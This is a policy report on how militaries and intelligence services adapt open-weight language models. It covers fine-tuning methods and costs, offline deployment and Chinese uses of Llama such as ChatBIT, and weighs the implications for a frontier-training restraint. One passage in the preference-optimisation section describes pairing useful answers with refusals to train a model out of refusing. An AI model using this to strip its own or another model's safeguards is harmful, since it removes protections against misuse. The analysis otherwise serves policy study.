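# Military and intelligence use of open-weight language models, and whether it could make frontier AI training dispensable for national security

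## What are open-weight models, and why does their military use matter for AI agreements?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, the "weights", so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. This report covers language models, which produce text, computer code and instructions for other software. Armed forces and intelligence services in China, the United States and allied countries adapt such models for their own work, partly because a downloaded model can run on a network with no link to the outside world. This use also matters for international agreements on AI. If governments ever negotiate limits on training more powerful models, defence officials will ask what their services would lose, and the answer will depend partly on what open-weight models can do.

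### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all of this computation is multiplying numbers that represent the text by very large tables of other numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's software feeds in real text and measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a great deal about grammar, facts, programming and reasoning. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) compares the model to a brain and the weights to the values wired inside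 it.

The weights are also an ordinary computer file. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive, and Meta runs the model on two desktop computers.

The developer of a closed model does not release its weights. Customers send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a customer, alter the model or withdraw it. Some developers will install a closed model inside a government's network, but on negotiated terms. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a 2024 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, judged such developers unlikely to let rival contractors modify their weights. That leaves a defence ministry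 dependent on one supplier for as long as it uses the system.

An open-weight release includes less than an open-source one, although companies and newspapers often use the terms interchangeably. A full open-source release includes the training data and code, so that others could rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A few research groups do publish everything. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2. Users can run and alter the weights of most models that armies would want, but cannot see what the models were trained on.

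A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, because anyone who has the file can make exact copies and run them without contacting the developer. Meta or Alibaba could delete a model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, or change the terms of the next release, but neither could delete or even count the copies on other people's disks. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that no central source of data shows where open models end up, because users can run them on any adequate machine. China's industry ministry puts downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion, according to People's Daily, though downloads are not the same as users. In March 2026, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

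A developer can withhold the next version of an open-weight model, but copies already released stay as capable as they were on the day of release. Anyone who holds a copy therefore keeps at least that level of capability, even if a ban comes later. However, the model's information about the world becomes outdated, and better models appear elsewhere.

### Training, adapting and running

People use "AI development" for three activities that differ enormously in cost, and that an agreement could treat in quite different ways.

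Frontier training produces a new model that is among the most capable in existence. Luong puts the training of Grok 4, the largest American run in a comparison of 2025 models, at 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The largest Chinese run, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, took 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth as many. These runs keep thousands of specialised chips working in parallel for long periods, and engineers have to plan for some of the chips failing. Very few organisations can pay for that. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI capital investment in 2025, though the same data centres also serve customers.

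Adaptation starts from weights that someone else has trained. Fine-tuning continues their training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. The Chinese display maker BOE fine-tuned domestic open models on its own factory data to build a model for its production lines, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model for Southeast Asian languages on top of Qwen. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model to train much smaller Qwen and Llama models in step-by-step reasoning, and these cost far less to run than R1.

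Running a model, called inference, uses its weights without changing them. The smallest open models, with around a billion parameters, fit on a phone, while the largest need a server or a pair of powerful desktops. Amazon (2026) reports that its open-weight model Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task on a set of software engineering problems.

There is no sharp line between frontier training and adaptation. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand intelligence reports is plainly adaptation. But if a state took the best public weights and trained them further with as much computing power as the original developer used, it would be doing something close to frontier training, and an agreement would need a rule for that case.

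### Who publishes, and why so many are Chinese

The best open-weight models of late 2026 are near-frontier models, some three to six months behind the best closed model on the market by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The main families are these:

- DeepSeek comes from a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund; TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) covers its October update.
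- Qwen, from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, spans many sizes and 119 languages.
- Kimi is the work of the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, whose K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models in Raschka's comparison.
- GLM comes from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, a spin-off of Tsinghua University that the US government put on a trade blacklist in January 2025.
- Llama, from Meta, was the base on which many Chinese laboratories first built; Meta's current open-weight model is Muse Spark Open.
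- Mistral, from the French company of the same name, is the leading European family.
- Nemotron comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, which also releases much of the training data; NVIDIA expects the first model of the next generation in early 2027.
- gpt-oss is a pair of models that OpenAI, otherwise a developer of closed models, released in August 2025.
- Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026, leads the American open-weight models in Raschka's comparison.

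Chinese models dominate actual use, at least where anyone can measure it. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, by Mozilla's count.

Companies release open-weight models partly for commercial reasons. Meinhardt and colleagues describe companies that give models away to attract users to their paid products. Alibaba sells cloud computing to firms that adopt its Qwen models. DeepSeek has no cloud business, but it has reportedly installed its models on the premises of Chinese public bodies. Open release also earns researchers a reputation abroad, and once a few companies had done it, the rest came under pressure to follow. Baidu, whose chief executive had prominently defended closed models, switched to open release in June 2025.

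American export controls on chips also help explain why Chinese laboratories release open models. These laboratories have less computing power than their American rivals, and Luong argues that wide adoption makes up for some of the difference, because outside users improve the models, which attracts more users. The Chinese state has encouraged openness since its 2017 AI development plan, and it presents open models to other countries as a contrast to American restrictions. Yet DeepSeek seems to have risen with little direct state help. Luong does not settle whether China favors openness as a strategy or has adopted it out of necessity. The answer matters to anyone who relies on China continuing to release open models, since a company that publishes because it is short of chips may stop once it has enough.

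American publishers have their own motives for releasing open models. NVIDIA sells the chips that run them and Amazon rents out the servers, so both gain when models are cheap and plentiful. They also sell customers control over the models. In *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, Briski (2026) offers European customers models they can tune with local data and run on their own infrastructure, which is close to what a defence ministry would ask for.

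None of these motives guarantees that companies will publish their best work. Meta returned to open weights in October 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*) but kept a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, to itself (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Governments may also intervene. Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get official approval before they share frontier models abroad. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, thought the alarm over this proposal overblown because the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology, but it would create an approval system that Beijing could later use for stricter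 control.

### Why licences barely restrain an army

Every open-weight release comes with a licence, and the licences for several of the main model families allow military use. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence, and Qwen and gpt-oss use the Apache 2.0 licence. Both are standard software licences that let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the files, with few conditions beyond keeping the copyright notice. Neither has an exception for weapons or espionage.

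Other developers write their own terms. Lambert surveyed these and found that many of the conditions concern money and branding. For example, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. This condition wouldn't apply to an army that runs the model for its own staff, because it isn't selling access. The Llama and Muse licences do include acceptable-use policies, which restrict what users may do with the model, and Google reserves a right to restrict use remotely in its terms for early versions of Gemma. Lambert adds that much of this has never come before a court.

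A developer would find it especially hard to enforce a licence against a foreign military. It would first have to learn of a licence violation on a secret network, and then find a court with power over a foreign army. Meta's terms did not stop Chinese military researchers from building the tool ChatBIT on a Llama model. Licences do more to constrain a defence contractor in the developer's own country, because the contractor has assets to lose and wants to keep doing business there. A government that wants to keep a model from an adversary has to act before the developer publishes it.

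### The question for an agreement

Some proposals for reducing the dangers of advanced AI would have states agree not to carry out or permit frontier training. Under such a frontier-training restraint, states could still adapt and run existing models.

Defence officials are likely to object to an agreement to stop training. Luong opens by claiming that the contest between the United States and China over AI will shape the balance of power for decades, and an official who believes that will be reluctant to give up the means of making better models. The CSIS brief compares the AI industry with shipbuilding, where the United States has fallen far behind China. It also raises the possibility that model training is a form of defence production, in which case agreeing to stop training would mean giving up some of that production.

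The same brief also lists benefits of open weights that could be used in reply: a defence ministry can run the model on its own infrastructure, retune it with government data as conditions change, and let several contractors compete to maintain it. The ministry can do all of this without training a frontier model itself. However, the brief was arguing against limits on publication, and it assumed that companies would keep training and releasing new models.

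Whether they could do so under a restraint would depend on where the agreement set its limit on training compute. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for government review. Grok 4's training exceeded that figure, and Qwen3-Max's fell well short of it. A limit at 10²⁶ would have let Alibaba continue as before, while a limit at 10²⁵ would have ruled out both runs, and probably many of those that produce near-frontier public models. The argument that public models weaken the officials' objection goes like this.

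Near-frontier models can do most of what armed forces and intelligence services want from a language model, and their weights are already public. Any state can copy those weights, adapt them with its own secret data and run them on its own machines. A state that gave up frontier training would therefore lose little security, and its defence officials would have less reason to oppose an agreement.

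Open-weight models may not remove the need for frontier training, however. Some tasks may need the best model available, and a government may care more about being ahead of its rival than about having enough capability. A military may also refuse to depend on a model trained by foreigners, and may want to keep chips and staff in reserve in case others break an agreement. Finally, open-weight models come from companies that train at or near the frontier, so effective limits on frontier training might also cut off the supply of better open-weight models.

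## How is a public model turned into a military tool, and what does it cost?

A defence ministry that relies on public models has to adapt them to military language and install them where it keeps its secret documents. Three papers describe such work in detail. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes TRACLM, a series of models that a US Army research centre tuned on Army doctrine. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the American company EdgeRunner AI built to run on soldiers' laptops. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by Korea University, Sungkyunkwan University and the South Korean arms company Hanwha Systems. The Army and Korean teams trained only on unclassified text, but the steps would be much the same with secret files.

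### Choosing a base model and building a dataset

Hardware and licence terms narrow the choice of base model. For the first TRACLM, Ruiz and Sell picked a three-billion-parameter model because it came from a reputable source, had a permissive licence and was a size their centre had already handled. They later moved to seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and then Mistral. EdgeRunner started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The Korean team's defence model, which a South Korean arms company helped build, is based on Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

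A base model downloaded from the internet and used without further training handles military jargon poorly. In October 2022, the Army centre ran an open model called T0 on classified networks during a large exercise, using it to summarise documents and sort them by topic. T0 did well on many tasks but worse on text full of Army terms and descriptions of equipment. The centre's analysts then downloaded more than 4,300 Army publications, which contained about 80 million tokens of text, compared with the trillions needed to train a model of this size from scratch.

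Doctrine manuals don't look like conversations, so the teams used other language models to turn them into questions and answers. For the third TRACLM, an open model called Mixtral wrote and graded about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs, and the team added 300,000 general ones. Park and colleagues produced 255,000 pairs from doctrine and defence news. They also scored their raw documents for quality and found that discarding the worst 15% improved the model, but discarding 30% made it worse than no filtering. *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that Chinese researchers have also built datasets from classified documents, live operational data and feedback from military personnel.

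### Supervised fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Some teams first continue the model's original training on raw documents. In the Korean project, this raised the score on a multiple-choice defence test from 72.0% to 78.5%. The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same kind of training to questions with reference answers so the model becomes more likely to give those answers.

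Too much specialised training can damage abilities the model already had. The usual remedy is to mix general examples into the specialised data. Park and colleagues' model averaged 61.7 on general tests when supervised fine-tuning included general examples, and 56.0 when it didn't.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, and the software must also store several working numbers for each one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory needed for a model with 70 billion parameters at more than 560 GB. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes each original table of weights, W, and trains a correction to it:

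W′ = W + BA

Suppose W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, as in a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Changing it directly means training 5,120 × 5,120 numbers, or 26.2 million. Low-rank adaptation instead trains two smaller tables, B with 5,120 rows and 8 columns, and A with 8 rows and 5,120 columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the software can add it to W. But B and A hold only 2 × 5,120 × 8 = 81,920 numbers, about 0.3% of the original count. The 8 is the "rank", and a higher rank allows a more complicated correction. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the unaltered model.

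Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and the file holding the changes from 350 GB to 35 MB. A ministry could therefore store one large model and a small file for each job, such as logistics or translation. It could also permanently add the changes (BA) to the original weights (W), so that the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original.

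Low-rank adaptation mostly saves memory. Every training example must still pass through the whole model, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out that the extra tables add some arithmetic. Training was still 25% faster in Hu and colleagues' measurements, because the software no longer computes changes to the frozen weights. The Army and Korean teams had models small enough to fine-tune in full, but Cheung describes low-rank adaptation as crucial to Chinese work on Llama.

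### Preference optimisation

Fine-tuning on good answers doesn't show a model what a bad answer looks like. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same question, one better than the other. The most common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × (g₁ − g₂))

Here g₁ is the logarithm of how many times more probable the better answer has become since this stage of training began, and g₂ is the same for the worse answer. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly a given difference between g₁ and g₂ affects the loss. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

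Park and colleagues made 19,000 such pairs by having a model write fluent but flawed answers, such as ones that left out a condition or confused two roles. They trained on these and 273,000 general pairs. The defence score rose only from 85.1% to 86.0%, but the general average recovered from 61.7 to 64.7.

The method could also reduce refusals. Public models refuse some requests that sound harmful, and many ordinary military questions sound harmful. A team could pair a useful answer with a refusal and train the model to prefer the answer. FitzGerald and colleagues were still preparing tests for refusals when they published.

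### Connecting the model to classified documents

Retrieval gives a model facts without changing its weights. Software splits a document collection into passages and indexes them by the words they contain and by lists of numbers that represent their meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the closest passages and gives them to the model with the question. As *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the model uses the excerpts while it answers but does not learn the documents.

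Retrieval suits secret material well. An analyst can add a new report to the index, query it immediately, and check the passage behind each answer. The software can also limit each search to files the user is cleared to read. Fine-tuning offers no such control, since a model trained on a secret report might reproduce parts of it for users without that clearance.

In the Korean tests, retrieval alone raised the ordinary Qwen3-8B's score from 77.3% to 80.9%, while the fully adapted model reached 86.0% without retrieval. Retrieval also increased the time per question from 0.37 to 3.94 seconds. The test probably understates what retrieval can do, because Park and colleagues prevented leakage by removing the passages on which the questions were based from the index, whereas a working analyst's index would contain the relevant document. The two methods can be combined, as they are in EdgeRunner's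 product.

### Compressing the model and installing it offline

Developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so 70 billion parameters fill about 140 GB, more than most single chips can hold. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely. At 4 bits each, the same model takes about 35 GB. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software groups the weights into small blocks, stores a shared scale for each block, and rounds every weight to the nearest available level. The scales take up a little extra space, and the rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate.

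Compression also helps with training. A method called QLoRA keeps the frozen weights at 4 bits and trains only the small added tables at higher precision. Ruiz and Sell note that QLoRA lets researchers fine-tune models with 70 billion parameters on consumer-grade graphics chips.

To install a model on an isolated, or "air-gapped", network, staff use a physical disk to bring in the weights and the software that runs them, then check the files and load them onto local machines. After that, no question or answer leaves the network, and the system keeps working if an enemy destroys a distant data centre or the link to it. FitzGerald and colleagues give this as a main reason for running models locally. They measured gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens per second on a MacBook Air, which is faster than most people read, and at 262 on a desktop graphics card, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet.

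Isolation makes upgrades slower because the ministry has to move each new base model onto the isolated network the same way as the first. A low-rank correction works only with the weights it was trained with, so the ministry can reuse its dataset but has to repeat the training.

### What it costs

By a standard rule, a training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

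Fine-tuning at roughly the scale of the Chinese military tool ChatBIT involves a model with 13 billion parameters and 100,000 dialogues. At an assumed 500 tokens per dialogue, one pass through the data covers 50 million tokens and takes 6 × 13 billion × 50 million operations, or about 4 × 10¹⁸. Pretraining the same model on the trillion tokens that Cheung cites for Llama-13B takes about 8 × 10²², or 20,000 times as many. The largest run listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶. The table converts these figures into time on a single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a reasonable assumption for a good data-centre chip.

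| Training run | Operations | Time on one chip |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 13 billion parameters on 100,000 dialogues | 4 × 10¹⁸ | under 3 hours |
| Pretraining the same model on a trillion tokens | 8 × 10²² | about 6 years |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 40,000 years |

The frontier run uses more than 100 million times as much compute as the fine-tuning. The gap has probably widened, because frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Low-rank adaptation would reduce the fine-tuning compute somewhat, and extra passes through the data would increase it, but neither would change the comparison much.

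Real projects cost more than the minimal example but are still cheap. The final TRACLM took 26 hours to train on four chips, or about 72 hours including the time to generate the questions and answers. Training the Korean model took about 166 chip-hours, using two or three chips at a time, which would cost about $830 at an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour.

The larger expense is people's time. EdgeRunner made more than 40 full training runs to find good settings, and three Army officers checked most of its test questions. Almost any state could afford this kind of work, and a limit on training compute low enough to stop it would also stop most other AI work.

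### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model can learn from text that a "teacher" model writes. A closed model can therefore serve as a teacher for anyone with access to it, including PLA researchers who could never download its weights. A team that has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

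The military projects already do this in a modest way, since larger models generated much of their training data. In the Korean project, Qwen3-30B generated the training answers, yet the adapted model, with about a quarter as many parameters, scored 86.0% on the defence test against Qwen3-30B's 78.1%. Qwen3-30B had access to the source documents when generating the answers but was tested without them. It remained ahead on general tests, with an average of 69.1 against 64.7.

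Training a model on a larger model's reasoning can also make it worse. FitzGerald and colleagues had the larger gpt-oss-120b write out reasoning steps for their whole training set, and their model did worse with those steps included in every comparison they ran. They suspect that it mainly needed to learn facts, and that simpler examples worked better for this.

### What adaptation cannot add

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts and terms, but giving it reasoning ability that it lacks is much harder. Adaptation mostly draws out and redirects abilities the model gained in its original training, which costs far less than creating them.

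Some of the best evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the software reinforces the attempts that succeed. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, raised a Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Twenty-six bytes seem too few to hold a new method of reasoning, so the model probably had the ability already. Qwen's original training may have included similar problems, though, which would make it an unusually easy case.

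*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested the idea more directly. It took 29 problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, and gave the original model 64 attempts at each. The original model solved all 29 at least once. Training had made the right answers more likely, which is still valuable because an analyst given 64 answers can't tell which are right.

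The limit exists because the software has no successful attempt to reinforce if a model never solves a problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that this limits standard methods but argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the problems, can push a model past its original limits. The study of the 29 problems also acknowledges that longer training can add modest real gains. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that how severe the limit is depends on the base model, the task and the length of training. It adds that reasoning learned from checkable problems carries over much less to general questions. This matters for intelligence work, where nobody may be able to check an assessment for years.

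FitzGerald and colleagues claim that EdgeRunner's small model matches GPT-5 on military tasks, but their tests don't establish this. On 5,000 general military questions, the small model made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at the medium reasoning setting. However, the company keeps its tests secret, and it generated those questions with a version of the process it used to generate the training data. On the only test that a human expert wrote from scratch, 142 questions on cyber operations, the small model made 39% more errors at the same setting. The paper counts this as a tie because there were too few questions to rule out chance. In the Korean tests, GPT-5 scored 92.2% with no military training, six points above the adapted model. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is well behind the frontier of late 2026.

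A state could try to close the remaining gap by running much longer reinforcement learning on a public model, but if this used enough computing power, it would amount to frontier training.

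## What did Chinese military researchers do with Llama in 2024?

The best-known military adaptation of a public model is ChatBIT, a question-answering tool that six Chinese researchers made by fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models. They described it in a Chinese defence journal in June 2024. It became news abroad that November, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The same day, the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published a longer analysis by Cheung that also covered Llama studies from two Chinese arms companies. Later accounts often misstate which model the team used and how well ChatBIT performed.

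### Who built ChatBIT, and what it was for

In *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to help analysts with open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news reports and websites. Three of the six researchers, including the lead author, Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, whose initials presumably gave ChatBIT its name. One worked at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, belonged to institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Academy researchers, to whom Cheung attributes ChatBIT, therefore made up only a third of the team. The Beijing Natural Science Foundation, a civilian funder, paid for the work, and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology publishes the journal in which it appeared.

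The researchers complained that existing language models invented facts too often for analysts to use them directly. To fix this, they collected about 100,000 dialogue records from the internet and fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on them. They probably used low-rank adaptation, since Cheung cites their paper when discussing that method. Because the records came from the internet, ChatBIT is no evidence of what the PLA could achieve by training on its secret files.

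The researchers tested question answering, but Pomfret and Pang quote them as also intending to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making.

### What the test scores measure

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with one other model, a general chatbot called Vicuna-13B. On 100-point scales, ChatBIT scored higher by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L.

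These measures compare a model's answer with a reference answer. BLEU counts how many of the short word sequences in the model's answer also occur in the reference, and marks down answers that are too short. ROUGE-1, in its original form, is the share of the reference's words that the model's answer contains. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. Researchers devised BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, where a good text should resemble one written by a person. They are poor tests of fact. Suppose the reference answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres":

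| Model's answer | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missile has a range of 800 kilometres | No | 7 of 8 words, 88% | 5 of 7 pairs, 71% |
| Its range is 300 km | Yes | 2 of 8 words, 25% | 0 of 7 pairs, 0% |

The false answer scores much higher. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but a lead of two or three points in word overlap can't establish that. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the phrasing of its training data, so if the reference answers resembled the 100,000 dialogues, ChatBIT would have gained points from its wording alone.

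Cheung describes how ChatBIT and Vicuna answered two questions. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT correctly described the laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. Asked about two Chinese metrics for judging weapons systems, ChatBIT gave a detailed explanation and Vicuna a superficial one. These examples show that ChatBIT could give good answers, but not how often it did, because the researchers chose the examples themselves.

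Vicuna was also a weak baseline, because it had not been trained for military tasks and was fifteen months old when the ChatBIT paper appeared. Outperforming it is little evidence of how ChatBIT would have compared with the better Chinese models of 2024.

### Where the "90%" figure comes from

Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed other models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. Anyone who read the press coverage quickly could have thought the 90% figure described ChatBIT itself. Cheung correctly attributes the figure to Vicuna, but describes it as a share of GPT-4's performance and credits Vicuna to Stanford.

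Vicuna's developers, a group from five universities including Stanford, had instead reported in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) that their model reached more than 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. They put 80 questions to the chatbots and used GPT-4 only to mark the answers, each out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The developers called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at marking mathematics and code.

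None of this gives a figure for ChatBIT. Its makers used different questions and a different kind of score, so their two or three points can't be added to Vicuna's 92%. Neither the ChatBIT test nor the Vicuna test compared a model's answers with GPT-4's.

### Which Llama it was

Zhang and colleagues almost certainly used the first generation of Llama, which Meta released in February 2023. They call their base model LLaMA-13B, with no "2", and Meta used those capitals for the first generation.

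Much of the confusion over which Llama model was used goes back to the Reuters report, which newspapers printed in differing versions. Pomfret and Pang's text names "Llama 2 13B" and dates it to February 2023, but Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2023) dates Llama 2's release to 18 July. Pakistan Today's version names "Llama 13B" instead. Cheung also writes that the base model was Llama 2, but cites Meta's February 2023 paper and a training corpus of one trillion tokens, both of which belong to the first generation of Llama. Later writers copied one version or the other. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, names Llama 2. Haver's *Artificial Eyes* (2025), a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, names Llama 13B.

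Meta's terms prohibited the work whichever generation of Llama the researchers used. The *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered the first models, allowed only non-commercial research and banned use for "military purposes". Meta's later terms also ban military use, along with espionage. But the older the base model, the less ChatBIT shows about what the PLA could do with newer models.

### Radar jamming and simulated forces

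The other two studies in Cheung's analysis come from companies that make weapons. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state-owned aerospace group, used Llama 2 in a simulation of an aircraft defending itself by jamming enemy radar. Llama chose the general settings for disrupting the radar, and agents trained by reinforcement learning made rapid adjustments as the opponent manoeuvred. According to Cheung, the combination raised the simulation's reward scores by about 25 to 31%.

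The reward is a score from a formula that the simulation's designers write, which adds points for results they want and deducts points for results they don't. A higher score shows that the agent got better at earning points in that simulation, but it is harder to say how much better it got at jamming.

Suppose the formula gives 10 points each time the aircraft breaks a radar's lock and deducts 1 point each time it uses the jammer. If two agents each break 12 locks, one using the jammer 40 times and the other 16 times, they score 120 − 40 = 80 and 120 − 16 = 104. The second score is 30% higher, although both agents broke the same number of locks. The percentage also depends on arbitrary choices in the formula. If every flight earned another 100 points for a safe return, the scores would be 180 and 204, a difference of 13%.

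Cheung reports that AVIC's agent jammed more successfully and wasted fewer actions, so its improvement was probably not only in efficiency. But the result depends on how accurately the simulation models the radar, and a real enemy would hide how its radars behave and change tactics in response. The study is reasonable evidence that a language model from 2023 can improve jamming in a simulation, but not that a Chinese aircraft can now escape a missile it could not escape before, or that Llama was the only model that would have helped.

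A research institute at the China North Industries Group Corporation (NORINCO), an arms maker under US sanctions, explored using language models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, to control computer-generated forces. These are the simulated troops and vehicles in military exercises. In NORINCO's design, the language model takes in data about terrain, threats and enemy movements and chooses a course of action for the whole force. It also supplies varied scripts for how individual units behave. Cheung reports no measured results for this work, only the expectation that it could make PLA training more realistic. A language model's mistakes are also less dangerous in an exercise than in combat, because the forces it controls are simulated.

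### Meta's reply

Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters that any use of the company's models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Pakistan Today printed a further statement in which Meta said the role of a "single, and outdated" version of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI.

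The researchers' use of Llama was unauthorised, but this had no practical effect. Under the first LLaMA licence, a user who broke the terms automatically lost the right to use the model but still had the file. *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*, by Nover, says that Meta took unspecified action against the developers, but Reuters reported only that Meta said it took measures to prevent misuse. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* reports that Meta did not answer when asked how it enforced its terms, and found no public case of enforcement. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence users.

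Meta was right that the model was old, since the company had reached Llama 3.2 by November 2024. But the word "single" doesn't fit the evidence, because AVIC and NORINCO had used Llama 2 in separate projects. The model's age also wasn't much of a safeguard, because Chinese researchers could download Llama 3.1 as easily as anyone else. Cheung cites a Chinese article on what Llama 3.1 meant for the country's AI industry. Academic papers also tend to describe models that were current a year or more before publication.

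Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 dialogues were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models, and questioned what the team could have achieved with so few. But those trillions are for original training, and fine-tuning needs far less data. Vicuna's developers used only about 70,000 conversations to fine-tune LLaMA-13B and spent around $300 on training. GPT-4 scored the resulting model at 694 points and the unmodified LLaMA-13B at 513. The team's dataset was therefore large enough to change how its model answered, though Pineau was right to doubt that it could add much underlying ability.

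### Did open release arm a rival?

Cheung concludes that licence restrictions are "paper tigers" and that adapted Llama models are improving China's defence capabilities. The evidence supports the first claim, since people at two PLA institutes and two arms companies modified Llama despite terms that forbade it. The second claim goes further than the evidence. Zhang and colleagues did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, Reuters could not confirm what it could do, and China's defence ministry did not respond to questions. Haver warns more generally that developers of such tools have an incentive to exaggerate how well they work. The RSIS commentary describes ChatBIT as designed for battlefield intelligence and operational decisions, but does not mention how little its makers had tested.

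No deployment is known, but the PLA would have good reason to keep quiet about a tool that worked, and it may keep its more sensitive projects out of journals altogether. Still, a seven-page article whose main result is a small lead over an old chatbot looks much more like an academic exercise than a description of a working system. The interest continued, and Haver found that Geng's institute applied in December 2024 for a patent on a specialised model that would write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites.

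The three studies are modestly encouraging for an agreement to forgo frontier training, because they show military researchers willing to build on models that someone else had trained and that were no longer the best available. But they don't show whether commanders found the results good enough to rely on, which a defence official would want to know before giving anything up.

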